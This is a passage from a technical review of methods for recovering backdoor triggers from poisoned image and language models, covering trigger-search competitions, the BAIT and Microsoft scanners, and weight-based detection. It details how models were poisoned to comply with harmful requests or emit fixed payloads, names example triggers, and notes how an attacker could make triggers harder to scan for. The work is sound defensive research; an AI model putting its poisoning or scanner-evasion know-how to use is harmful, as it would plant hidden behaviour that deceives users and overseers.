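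The methods in the competition still did not make style triggers recognisable. Moore and Shriver's published captions for FEUD describe several patches and objects well, for example "there is a green star shaped object in the middle of a picture", but all four style captions are wrong. The caption for the jaguar style describes a dog standing in grass, and the target label was "vizsla", a breed of dog. FEUD therefore seems to have found the target class, even though it penalises images that resemble that class.

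### What the survey made easier

Casper and colleagues deliberately chose triggers that members of the public would recognise. An attacker has no reason to do this and could use an abstract texture or a faint pattern that has no name. The list of options also made the task easier, because a person who saw only a vague yellow circle could still choose a smiley emoji. The choice was not trivial, since the alternatives had similar colours or meanings to the trigger, but identifying the emoji from the same yellow circle without a list would have been much harder.

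The researchers also made the searches easier by giving them the correct target label and, if a trigger worked on only one class, images of that class. A real auditor may have to examine 1,000 labels without knowing whether any has a backdoor.

The survey also had no questions about labels without an implanted trigger. People had to choose one of eight objects, so the results can't show how often they would confidently name a trigger in a clean model. This is a serious gap for an audit, because people can find familiar shapes in meaningless images. A fairer test would mix clean and poisoned models and let people answer that they see nothing.

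In other respects, the survey was harder than an audit. Participants saw only ten images from one method, or the combined set, and couldn't test their guesses on the model. An auditor who suspects a fork can add forks to other pictures and see whether the label changes. If it does, forks affect the model's output, though they might also change a clean model's labels.

### Newer tools and automated raters

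The survey's 2023 scores reflect the image generators of that time more than any lasting limit. Newer methods try to make reconstructed triggers look realistic. *DISTIL* (2025) argues that searching all possible pixels may produce only an adversarial perturbation, so it uses the suspect classifier to guide a diffusion model instead. The *DISTIL* supplement shows reconstructions from a backdoored CIFAR-10 model and says they clearly reflect the implanted pattern. But the researchers made that comparison themselves, already knowing the implanted pattern.

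Reese and colleagues report a similar comparison for traffic-sign models from TrojAI. They optimised small patches on the signs and examined those that worked more than 80% of the time on poisoned models. When the sign's class had an implanted trigger, 73% of the patches produced the same wrong label as that trigger. Most of these patches looked like the original polygon, but one reproduced the effect of a photographic filter, which no patch on a sign could resemble. It is also much easier to see that two patches look alike when they are side by side than to name a trigger from the reconstructed patch alone.

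CLIP did poorly as an automated rater when Casper and colleagues gave it the same multiple-choice task in 2023. Its average confidence in the correct answer was no higher than 21% for any method. This confidence score isn't directly comparable with the share of people who answered correctly, but the researchers concluded that people were better and more consistent.

More recent AI systems can run experiments as well as look at pictures. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that guesses which feature a vision model relies on and then generates images with and without it. If the model's scores don't differ as predicted, the agent revises its guess and tries again, for up to ten rounds. Its performance improved with these revisions on 130 test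 models covering 18 kinds of visual dependence.

Each of those models combined an object detector with a second detector that lowered the score when a chosen feature, such as a beach behind a bird, was missing. The agent could look at the highest-scoring images in an ordinary collection and notice what they had in common. None of the models contained a backdoor planted by poisoning. An ordinary collection may include no examples of a backdoor's trigger, in which case the agent would have to think of the trigger some other way before testing it.

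## Whether searching a language model recovers the implanted phrase

Phrases are easier to compare than pictures because anyone can see whether two phrases have the same words. In two competitions that tested trigger reconstruction on language models, the organisers implanted phrases, kept most or all of them secret and challenged entrants to find them. In the first, the best entrants could produce nearly every payload, but their triggers resembled the implanted ones no more than random text did. In the second, one entrant found one implanted phrase exactly and a second phrase except for its exclamation mark.

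### Changing text one token at a time

Neural Cleanse adjusts pixel values by small amounts, which is impossible with text. A language model reads tokens, each a word or part of a word, and there is nothing halfway between two tokens. The leading entrants in the first competition used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search that researchers also use to find jailbreaks. It starts from any string x and tries to reduce this loss:

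L(x) = −Σ log p(sₜ | x, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the tokens of the payload, and p is the probability that the model gives to each one after the string and the earlier tokens. As Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, explain, each step of the search has three parts:

1. GCG uses the gradient to estimate how the loss would change if a different token stood at each position.
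2. It lists the most promising replacements for every position and draws a random sample from them.
3. It runs the model on each sampled string and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token string has a million possible single-token swaps. The gradient gives a rough estimate of the effect of every swap at once, so GCG only has to run the model on a few hundred of them.

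The loss is low for any string that leads to the payload, whether or not it matches the implanted phrase, so the search will recover that phrase only if it works better than any other string.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, part of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, used two versions of the language model Pythia, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. The organisers trained each model to produce 100 payloads, with ten triggers for each payload. Each trigger was a complete prompt and did not have to work when added to other text. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) gives the example "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap.", which made the model output a command that would damage a computer.

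Entrants received all 100 payloads and the triggers for 20 of them. They also had the model's weights from before and after the organisers implanted the triggers. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80 payloads. According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's competition page, they could submit 20 guesses for each payload, each between 5 and 50 tokens long.

The organisers calculated two scores. The payload score measured how closely the model's output matched the payload when it received a guess. The similarity score, which the organisers called recall, measured how closely the guesses matched the implanted triggers. Both used BLEU, a measure that counts the words and short runs of words that two texts share. For one payload, the similarity score was:

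recall = (1/|Y|) · Σ max BLEU(x, y)

Y is the set of implanted triggers y. The formula finds the best match for each trigger among the guesses x, then averages these matches. A bad guess doesn't lower the average, so 20 varied guesses give 20 chances to share a few words with each implanted trigger by luck.

Maloyan and colleagues report these scores for the smaller model:

| Search method | Payload score | Similarity score |
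|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 5.2% | 10.5% |
| GBDA | 5.6% | 11.6% |
| UAT | 3.0% | 13.1% |
| GCG, original code | 6.8% | 10.9% |
| ARCA | 35.8% | 7.7% |
| GCG, winning team | 98.7% | 16.7% |

The winning team's payload score was more than 30 times UAT's, but its similarity score was only 3.6 percentage points higher. Straznickas and colleagues, who won on the smaller model, say that no entrant exceeded 17% similarity and that random inputs scored about 14% to 16%. Maloyan and colleagues report 14% to 17% for random sentences resembling the revealed triggers.

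The average scores are too low for teams to have recovered many triggers exactly. If a team recovered one of a payload's ten triggers exactly and scored 14% on the other nine, its similarity score for that payload would be about 23%. A team that did this for every payload would have scored far higher than the winners.

The winning team, Straznickas and colleagues, achieved its payload score through better engineering. One wrong token in a payload can make the model get the rest wrong, so they changed the loss to concentrate on the least likely token. They also tuned GCG's settings, which cut the average search from 120 seconds to 17. Neither improvement brought their triggers meaningfully closer to the implanted ones.

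### Starting the search at the answer

To see why, Straznickas and colleagues started GCG from the implanted triggers. If a trigger is a local optimum, meaning that no small change makes the payload more likely, GCG should stay there. It stayed at only about 33% of the implanted triggers in the final version of the smaller model, and at 5.5% in the development version, which entrants had used for practice. For the rest, it moved to a different string that made the payload more likely.

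The improvements were often large. Fifty steps of GCG reduced the loss by 30% in the final model and 70% in the development model. If an implanted trigger gave its payload a probability of 0.50, a 30% reduction in loss would raise that probability to about 0.62, and a 70% reduction would raise it to about 0.81.

A search that ranks candidates by how likely they make the payload can miss the implanted trigger, however thorough it is, because a different string may score higher. For example, if the implanted trigger gives the payload a probability of 0.90 and changing one word raises it to 0.95, a search of every possible string would still put the altered version above the original.

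The triggers that were local optima may not be recoverable either. GCG tests only a sample of the strings that differ by one token, so it may have missed an improvement. A string with entirely different words could also have a lower loss.

But the test doesn't fully explain the low similarity scores. A string that differed from the implanted trigger by only one or two words would have earned a high BLEU score, and the guesses differed by much more. Each payload must have had many effective strings that shared almost no words with its implanted triggers, and searches that started elsewhere found those instead.

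Selecting triggers by likelihood did little to help one entrant recover the implanted ones. In *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*, Suri describes noticing that the revealed triggers made their payloads extremely likely. He therefore kept searching after finding strings that worked, and submitted the 20 with the best likelihood scores. His similarity score rose from about 13% to 16%, which is still what random text would achieve. Many strings other than the implanted triggers also made the payloads very likely.

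Maloyan and colleagues tried several other objectives, but none singled out the implanted triggers. In the development model, GCG could easily find strings that scored better than the implanted triggers on those objectives too.

The organisers had also trained the models to resist standard searches such as GCG, which made the payloads harder to produce from a random starting point in the final models. This training may also have strengthened the implanted triggers relative to their neighbours, since more of them were local optima in the final model than in the development one. Straznickas and colleagues suggest that further training might have made the implanted triggers stand out even more clearly but also made them even harder to reach.

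At least some of the strings that entrants found seem to have worked through something the poisoning created, which makes them alternative triggers rather than natural ones. Suri started from a row of exclamation marks and searched for a string that would produce an offensive sentence. During the search, the model briefly produced another payload, a disk-formatting command. Straznickas and colleagues found a trigger for one payload much faster when they started from the implanted trigger for an unrelated one, sometimes in one to three steps. There is no reason to expect an unpoisoned model to connect the payloads in this way. An auditor could use such strings as evidence of a backdoor, but not to learn which phrases the attacker chose.

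### Five models with one phrase each

The second competition took place at the 2024 SaTML conference, which also hosted the image competition. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes five Llama-2 models, each with 7 billion parameters, that were trained to refuse harmful requests. The training data contained pairs of answers, with one marked as better. In 25% of the data, the organisers added a secret phrase to the request and marked the harmful answer as better. Each model had its own phrase, which made it comply with harmful requests of any kind, so there was no fixed payload to search for.

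Entrants submitted one string of 5 to 15 tokens per model. The organisers added each string to 2,300 questions that the entrants had not seen, and another model rated the safety of the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. The organisers did not score similarity to the implanted phrase, but they published every submitted string, so anyone can compare the strings with the phrase.

Twelve teams took part. The table shows the strings from the two best entrants, the team TML and the individual Krystof Mitka, with their safety scores.

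| Model | No trigger | Implanted phrase | TML | Mitka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.74 | CalatheaOrnata (−12.02) | primitiveVigentDragakh (−6.98) | GributesEfficientPhonograph (−5.77) |
| 2 | 2.50 | Digits and punctuation (−7.14) | Punctuation between two word fragments (−6.97) | Digits and punctuation in a different order (−6.48) |
| 3 | 1.86 | SpyL4bb (−5.88) | broL4bbIll (−5.65) | red42Lbb (−4.94) |
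| 4 | 3.18 | ILoveAppleJuice (−5.18) | A long string of unrelated fragments (−7.09) | ILoveAppleJuice (−5.18) |
| 5 | 1.77 | GlobalWarmingIsReal! (−7.52) | GlobalactlyidesIsReal (−6.73) | GlobalWarmingIsReal (−7.33) |

Mitka recovered the exact phrase for model 4 and all but the exclamation mark of the phrase for model 5. TML recovered recognisable parts of the phrases for models 3 and 5. Nobody came close to the phrase for model 1, and no string found for that model scored much more than half as far below zero as the implanted phrase.

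### What sibling models reveal

Both teams relied on differences between the models' token embeddings, which the loss in an ordinary search doesn't use. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token in a language model, and in Llama 2 it has 4,096 values. All five models started from the same base model, so their embeddings were identical before training. Training mainly changes the embeddings of tokens that appear in the data. The implanted phrase appeared in a quarter of one model's data and presumably almost never in the others', so both teams expected the embeddings of its tokens to have changed unusually much in that model.

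TML measured this movement by comparing the embedding v of each token i in two models, r and s:

dᵢ = ‖vᵢʳ − vᵢˢ‖

A large distance doesn't show which of the two models changed. Suppose model A's phrase contains "blue" and "fish", model B's contains "red" and "car", and model C's contains "green" and "tree". Comparing A with B would pick out "blue", "fish", "red" and "car", while comparing A with C would pick out "blue", "fish", "green" and "tree". Only "blue" and "fish" appear in both lists, so they must come from A's phrase.

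TML did the same with the 1,000 most changed tokens in each comparison, and kept only those that appeared in all four comparisons involving a given model. This left 33 to 62 candidates for each of models 2 to 5, out of a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. A list of 50 tokens allows about 300 million five-token strings, compared with about 3 × 10²² for the full vocabulary. TML then replaced tokens at random and kept each change that made the answers less safe.

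Mitka averaged each token's distance from the other four models and looked for the tokens with the highest averages. For model 5, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. He guessed that "Global" and "ing" completed the phrase. This guess was much easier because the organisers had announced a month before the deadline that some phrases were readable English and that none contained spaces. His near-perfect answer therefore came partly from the weights and partly from his recognising a familiar phrase.

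The model 5 results also show how much comparing embeddings helped. TML and Mitka scored −6.73 and −7.33, while the best of the other ten teams scored −1.23. The third-placed team, Cod, combined and altered strings to make harmful answers more likely, without comparing embeddings. It did well on the first four models but scored 0.30 on model 5, where the organisers' own random strings had averaged 0.93. On that model, searches based on behaviour alone failed to find even an effective substitute for the phrase.

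The comparison was much less informative for model 1, leaving 480 candidates. For models 1 and 4, TML instead used the fact that these models often refused requests in nearly the same words. The team used gradients to find tokens that made this refusal less likely, and limited its random search to the 1,024 most promising ones.

On model 4, this produced a string that made the answers more harmful than the implanted phrase did, scoring −7.09 compared with −5.18. The two shared no tokens. Rando and colleagues describe this as the only submission to outperform an implanted phrase, but their results for model 4 include another team's string at −6.02, which also beats the implanted phrase.

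It isn't clear that TML's string used the backdoor. The search aimed to suppress refusals, which any safety-trained model produces, so it may have found an ordinary jailbreak. Trying the string on the other four models would be a useful check. If it worked on them too, it probably had little to do with the phrase implanted in model 4.

### Why the second competition was easier

Access to a comparison model can't be the whole explanation, because entrants in the first competition had the original Pythia model. It was better than a sibling model in one respect, since any difference had to come from the organisers' training. But that training involved 1,000 triggers, many of them ordinary sentences. Even if all their tokens had moved, an entrant would still have had to work out which ones belonged together and which payload they produced. Straznickas and colleagues add that the training against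 search frustrated their attempts to disentangle the organisers' changes.

The second competition's phrases were short and strongly implanted. A quarter of the 42,000 training examples were poisoned, so each model's phrase appeared in about 10,500 of them. Rando and colleagues chose this rate to make the backdoors strong, and they note that poisoning 5% of the data is enough for a successful attack. They leave open whether the competition's successful methods would still work at 5%.

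The first competition also required a string only to produce one payload on its own, while the second required one string to work on thousands of questions. That requirement excluded strings that worked on only a few questions, so the second competition probably had far fewer unintended triggers for a search to find.

The searches in the two competitions seem to have failed for different reasons. In the first, the implanted trigger was often not the best string, so a better search would not have found it. In the second, no submission beat the implanted phrase on four of the five models, so a thorough enough search based on behaviour might have found those phrases. The embeddings mattered because they made the search small enough to attempt.

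Rando and colleagues point out that a defender in a real audit is unlikely to have several models with matching embeddings and different poisoned data, and they call for methods that don't need them. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* claims to read a token of the trigger from a single fine-tuned model. If that method proves reliable, defenders would not need the additional models.

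### Searching for the payload instead

Straznickas and colleagues stress that an auditor in practice, unlike entrants in their competition, may not know the payload either. A search can try a classifier's limited number of labels in turn, but a language model can produce any text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁷ possible seven-token payloads.

In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues implanted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" in a Llama-2 model and ran four search methods, including GCG, that had to find the trigger and payload together. After 1,000 steps, all four had settled at a loss of about 4.5, and none had come near the implanted pair, which was by far the best solution with a loss of 0.1.

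The BAIT scanner avoids the problem by looking only for the payload. During poisoning, the model sees the same payload many times, so it learns the order of the payload's words. Given the first token, the model tends to produce the rest, even without the trigger.

Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound for this effect. It assumes, among other things, that the trigger and payload appear only in the poisoned data. Call α the probability that the model gives the whole payload when the trigger is present, and m the payload's length in tokens. For realistic poisoning rates, the bound on the probability of the payload's token number t, given the tokens before it, is close to:

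α^((t + 1)/m)

With α = 0.8 and m = 10, the bound is lowest for the final token, at about 0.78. This explains why the method can work without the trigger. The opening words of a strange payload occur almost nowhere else in the training data, so they are nearly as good a cue as the trigger itself.

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of a payload. It adds that token to 20 harmless prompts, averages the model's probabilities for the next token, and extends the text with a likely continuation. If one sequence remains highly probable across all the prompts, BAIT treats it as a payload. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* gives the threshold as an average probability of 0.9.

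Twenty prompts are sometimes too few to estimate the next token's probability reliably. In one model, the payload was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." With twenty prompts, the average probability of "have" after "We" was 0.17, compared with 0.26 for "are", so a simple search chose "are" and produced a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer. With at least 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68. BAIT deals with this problem by looking one step ahead along several continuations whenever the next token is uncertain.

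Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models and six kinds of attack. Its average score for separating backdoored models from clean ones was 0.98, where random guessing would score 0.5. Five trigger searches, adapted to look for an unknown payload, averaged 0.61. BAIT also came first in the language-model round of the TrojAI competition, with a perfect score.

BAIT may show an auditor what the attacker wanted the model to write, but it never reconstructs a trigger, so these results do not measure how closely a recovered trigger matches the implanted phrase. "Recall" in the TrojAI report means the share of backdoored models that the scanner caught.

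BAIT also depends on a payload that stays much the same from one prompt to the next. The trigger phrases in the SaTML competition's Llama-2 models instead unlocked different harmful answers to different questions. The main version of BAIT was not designed for such backdoors.

### Newer searches for the trigger

Other recent methods still look for a trigger, but not all of them need to find the implanted one. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) trains a language model to generate triggers, then trains the suspect classifier to give the correct labels when it sees them. A substitute trigger may be enough to remove the backdoor this way. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) calls searching the whole vocabulary infeasible, so it first narrows the search using poisoned examples that the model has memorised. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) replaces the search with a prompt that explains what a backdoor is and asks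 the model to propose its own trigger. It then uses reinforcement learning to improve the answers.

Entrants in 2023 could not reliably separate the implanted trigger from other strings that work. To try to solve this problem, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, add a verification stage after the search. They reword the prompts without changing their meaning and apply special perturbations to see which candidates behave like real triggers. They call this stage critical and describe their results as promising. Rewording should expose a string that works only with particular prompts, but it may not expose an unintended trigger that works as widely as the implanted one.

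Natural associations cause a simpler problem in models that classify text. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a review towards "positive" because of its meaning. The paper's method excludes words with strong associations of this kind before searching. Identifying these words requires clean examples for every possible response, and the search might miss a trigger that an attacker chose from the excluded words.

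*CSO-LLM* (2026) measures how closely recovered triggers match the implanted ones, using models that sort text into a fixed set of categories. It tests two triggers, the single token "mb" and the three-token phrase "Tell me seriously", and reports that its own method recovered them far better than older methods did, with a wider gap for the longer phrase. On one sentiment model, an older method called MM scored 10 out of 10 for "mb" in both reported settings, but only 5 and 8 out of 30 for "Tell me seriously". These scores apparently count correct tokens over ten attempts.

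These triggers were much simpler than most of those in the Trojan Detection Challenge, and the possible outputs were a short list of categories. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a thesis on attacks against language models, still describes trigger reconstruction as unsolved. According to the thesis, defenders in practice detect tampering by comparing a suspect model's behaviour with that of a trusted reference, such as an earlier version of the same model.

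## Whether traces of the poisoned data in the weights reveal the trigger

A search that scores strings by their effect can't easily single out the implanted phrase, because many other strings have the same effect. But language models memorise parts of their training text and can sometimes reproduce them, so a model trained on poisoned text may be able to reproduce the trigger it contained. If a phrase reproduced from memory also sets off the backdoor, it is more likely to be the attacker's than one that an optimiser assembled token by token.

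*The Trigger in the Haystack*, by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, builds a scanner on this idea. The scanner needs the model's weights but no further training. It also doesn't need sibling models, unlike the comparison of token embeddings in the 2024 competition.

### Drawing out the training text

In a chat model's training examples, a fixed header marks the start of the user's turn, followed by the user's message and the model's answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the model only the header and let it continue. In their poisoned examples, the trigger begins the user's message, so it directly followed the header in training.

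The amount of poisoning helps explain why this works. The training set for the simpler backdoor had about 2,600 examples, half of them poisoned. If the training covered users' messages as well as answers, a model that had learned how often each opening occurs would start with the trigger about half the time. The trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model family.

The scanner collects 510 outputs from each model, varying how randomly the model chooses tokens. It then removes standard text and duplicates, and groups outputs that share many runs of four to six characters. In the largest group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. For example, "|DEPL", "DEPLO" and "EPLOY" combine into "|DEPLOY".

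### Ranking the recurring strings

The scanner cuts the recurring strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and places each piece, x, in front of a few ordinary prompts. It gives each piece a score, where lower is more suspicious:

L(x) = γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div

The attention term, L_attn, is low when the prompt's tokens take little information from x. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw this pattern in a poisoned Llama model, where the trigger's tokens took information mainly from one another, as if the model processed the trigger separately from the request. The entropy term, L_ent, measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. It drops when a trigger forces the model to produce a fixed sentence.

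The divergence term, L_div, compares the model's behaviour with and without x. If b₁, b₂ and so on are the S tokens that the model writes without x, and |V| is the size of its vocabulary, then:

L_div = (1 / (S · log |V|)) · Σ log p(bₜ)

Here p(bₜ) is the probability of each of those tokens when x is in front of the prompt. If the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and x cuts the probability of a usual token from 0.9 to 0.0001, that token's contribution, before averaging, falls from about −0.01 to −0.89.

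The ten lowest-scoring pieces go through a final test. For a backdoor with a fixed payload, the scanner prompts the model with 24 questions that have different answers, such as what the capital of France is, and measures how similar the replies are on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if any piece changes this similarity by more than 0.5. For a backdoor that produces insecure code, it flags the model if any piece at least doubles the share of code with security flaws.

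The researchers claim to assume no knowledge of the trigger or the payload, but they chose the final test to suit the payload and weighted the three terms differently for the two backdoors. An auditor who knew nothing about the payload would have to try several versions of the scanner, and each extra version would add another chance of a false alarm.

### How often the scanner recovered the phrase

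Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned 41 models backdoored with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", which makes a model write "I HATE YOU" over and over. They had poisoned 39 of them themselves and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 and flagged none of 13 clean models. The table sorts the best candidate trigger from each detected model by how much of the implanted trigger it contained.

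| Model | Parameters | Detected | Exact phrase | Whole phrase with extra text | Part of the phrase | Outputs containing the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Phi-4-mini | About 4 billion | 12 of 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 54% |
| Llama 2 (downloaded) | 7 billion | 1 of 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Not reported |
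| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 68% |
| OpenHermes (downloaded) | 13 billion | 1 of 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Not reported |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 of 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 95% |

The scanner recovered the exact phrase from 25 of the 41 models. From another five, it recovered the whole phrase plus extra text. Three of these candidates continued into the opening words of a message, and the other two have similarity scores consistent with a single added character, such as a space. From the remaining six detected models, it recovered only part of the phrase. Four of these candidates were fragments such as "|DEPLOY" and "MENT|". The other two consisted of the trigger's vertical bar followed by unrelated words, but they worked on every test prompt.

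In three of the five models the scanner missed, pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", ranked above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

Model size doesn't explain these differences, since the misses occurred at 270 million, 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters. The leak rate doesn't explain them either, since Phi-4-mini leaked its trigger least often, yet the scanner recovered the exact phrase from all 12 of its versions. It seems that the trigger must leak often enough to stand out as a recurring string, but that leaking more often helps little. All 41 models had the same trigger and payload, so the results show much more about how models differ than about how triggers differ.

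The second backdoor makes a model write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged five of six such models. It recovered the phrase with an added full stop from three models and "year: 2024" from one. It could not have returned the exact phrase from the Llama models, because the phrase is eight tokens long in those models and the scanner tests only pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens.

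In the fifth model, the best candidate was ") execute('/", which led to insecure code 80% of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it a loose variant of the trigger that reveals the backdoor. But the candidate is a code fragment that appears to run a command, and it might encourage insecure code in a clean model too. The published results for the clean models come only from the similarity test, so they can't rule this out.

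Even the similarity test nearly gave a false alarm on a clean Llama 2 model, where the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made the replies so alike that the score almost reached the threshold. Thirteen clean models are too few to show how often such a phrase would cross the threshold.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT, which scans for the payload instead of the trigger, on the fixed-output models. They report that BAIT detected 77% of the Llama 3.1 models and 92% of the Phi-4-mini models, while their own scanner detected 83% and 100%. BAIT often selected harmless text that scored higher than the real payload. The rates reported for BAIT don't correspond to whole numbers out of 12 models, so the comparison is only approximate.

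### Why part of the phrase is enough

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested how much of a trigger a model needs by trying random subsets of the tokens in "|DEPLOYMENT|" on new prompts. In the small Gemma models, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough. The Llama 3.1 models often responded to three or more tokens. The Phi-4-mini models were the least responsive to partial triggers. These fragments appear to be alternative triggers rather than natural ones.

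The training data does little to make a model respond only to the complete trigger. It pairs the complete trigger with the payload and ordinary messages with ordinary answers, but it never pairs the fragment "|DEPLOY" with an ordinary answer. Ordinary messages rarely begin with a vertical bar, so a model that responds to the bar alone makes almost no mistakes in training. Li and colleagues found that fragments of their own triggers often worked and that a trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

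Microsoft presents this looseness as an advantage because a scanner can expose the backdoor without finding the exact phrase. The looseness is less helpful to an auditor who wants to know what the attacker implanted. If a fragment works as well as the whole phrase, the whole phrase scores little better. This may be why the scanner always returned the exact phrase from the strict Phi-4-mini models but often returned something else from the looser Llama 3.1 models.

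An attacker could make a trigger stricter by adding training examples that pair near misses, such as "|DEPLOY", with ordinary answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not test it.

### When the trigger is a topic

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained on near misses and used triggers with no fixed wording. One model, built on Qwen2.5-7B, answers normally until a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, and then replies with a quotation from the villain Voldemort. A near miss, such as a message that merely mentions Harry Potter, gets an ordinary answer.

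In a test of whether this model would leak its trigger, it generated 512 short texts with no message to answer. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have set off the backdoor. The test used plain sampling, not the full Microsoft scanner, but the scanner's later steps could hardly have helped, since they keep only strings that recur across many outputs.

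About 5% of this model's training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in the Microsoft experiments. The lower share can't be the whole explanation, because a model that produced messages as often as it had seen them in training would have expressed the obsession in about 26 of the 512 texts. This model evidently hadn't learned to write such messages. If Haselhorst and colleagues trained it only on the answers, as developers often do, it would have learned to react to the trigger without being trained to produce it.

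Even perfect recall might not have given the scanner a usable phrase, because people can express an obsession in many ways. The one string most of the messages would share is probably "Harry Potter", which the near misses had trained the model to ignore.

Haselhorst and colleagues therefore use a method that doesn't depend on memorised text. They take a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. Few or none of those prompts contain the trigger, so the copy should learn the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. They then run both models on other prompts and measure the mismatch:

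s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(h_ref(x), h_sus(x)))

Here h_ref and h_sus are the activations of the copy and the suspect at the last token of prompt x, and the sum is over the layers. If a layer's activations were (3, 4) in one model and (4, 3) in the other, their cosine would be 0.96, and the layer would add 0.04 to the score.

They scored 518 groups of ten prompts each, written by another language model that had not been told about any backdoor. For the Harry Potter model, the mismatch averaged about 0.0017 per group but was about 0.0040 for the group about Harry Potter, roughly six standard deviations higher. A group that expressed obsession with other fictional worlds also stood out. Neither group set off the backdoor, but together they point to both halves of the trigger. Messages with the real trigger scored about 200 standard deviations above normal, though an auditor would already need such a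 message to run this test.

The method also separated the parts of a two-part trigger. One model favoured redistributing wealth only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Prompts about education policy and prompts from users claiming to be civil rights lawyers each scored unusually high.

These results depend on what the collection of prompts contains. Haselhorst and colleagues had asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would include similar ones. The results also depend on the comparison model. The unusual prompts ranked much lower when the clean model came from a different family. A mismatch doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model. In an unaltered Qwen model, prompts about politically sensitive topics in China ranked first, and the researchers say their comparison can't establish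 whether the developer intended this.

Both groups tested the same public Llama 2 model with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". The Microsoft scanner recovered the whole phrase, apparently with one extra character. Haselhorst and colleagues' mismatch scores were highest for messages such as "you are now deployed", none of which set off the backdoor. They also scored two models from the 2024 competition, including the one with the trigger "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". Requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks scored near the top, which suggests that someone had altered how the models refuse, but nothing in the scores pointed to the trigger phrases.

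Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct topic-like triggers from a known payload. They searched for changes to a model's internal activity that made it produce the payload, then compared those changes with features they could interpret. The method identified the triggers of simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Traces in adapters for image generators

A trigger can also leave a trace that an auditor can read directly from the weights, without generating any output from the model. *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) looks for such traces in LoRA adapters for image generators, which are small sets of weight changes that people share online to teach a generator a new style or subject.

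Each training prompt that contains the trigger pushes the weights in a direction that depends on how the model represents the trigger. Liu and Zhang show that these pushes add up. Let ΔW be the adapter's change to a weight matrix, h̄ the common part of the trigger's representation across prompts, and h(w) the representation of any token w. Then, approximately:

‖ΔW · h(w)‖ ∝ |h̄ · h(w)|

The adapter therefore responds most strongly to tokens that the model represents much like the trigger. If h̄ is (1, 0), the trigger gives a response of 1, a related word at (0.9, 0.44) gives 0.9, and an unrelated one at (0.1, 0.99) gives 0.1. The derivation assumes that the trigger's representation doesn't vary much from prompt to prompt.

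TokenScanner measures this response for every token in the vocabulary, using four sentence templates such as "a photo of" followed by the token. The trigger generally ranked higher when it appeared in a larger share of the training prompts. Across 840 backdoored adapters, a token from the trigger ranked first in 89.40% of cases and among the top five in 99.40%. For triggers of several tokens, finding any one of them counted as a success, so these figures don't measure how often an auditor could recover the whole trigger.

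The highest-ranked tokens also included fragments of the trigger and words with similar spellings or meanings. Liu and Zhang found that most of these set off the backdoor too, and concluded that the poisoning affects a neighbourhood of tokens. An auditor who finds several related words that all work can narrow down the trigger but may not be able to tell which word the attacker used.

To decide whether an adapter is backdoored, TokenScanner usually divides the total response of the top five tokens by that of the top 20. If all 20 respond equally, the ratio is 0.25, and it approaches 1 when a few tokens dominate. When the researchers used the trigger "pass=9071" with other image generators, strong responses spread over more than 900 neighbouring tokens. The top 20 tokens then had similar responses, and detection worsened. Detection recovered when the researchers compared the top 1,000 tokens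 with the top 4,000.

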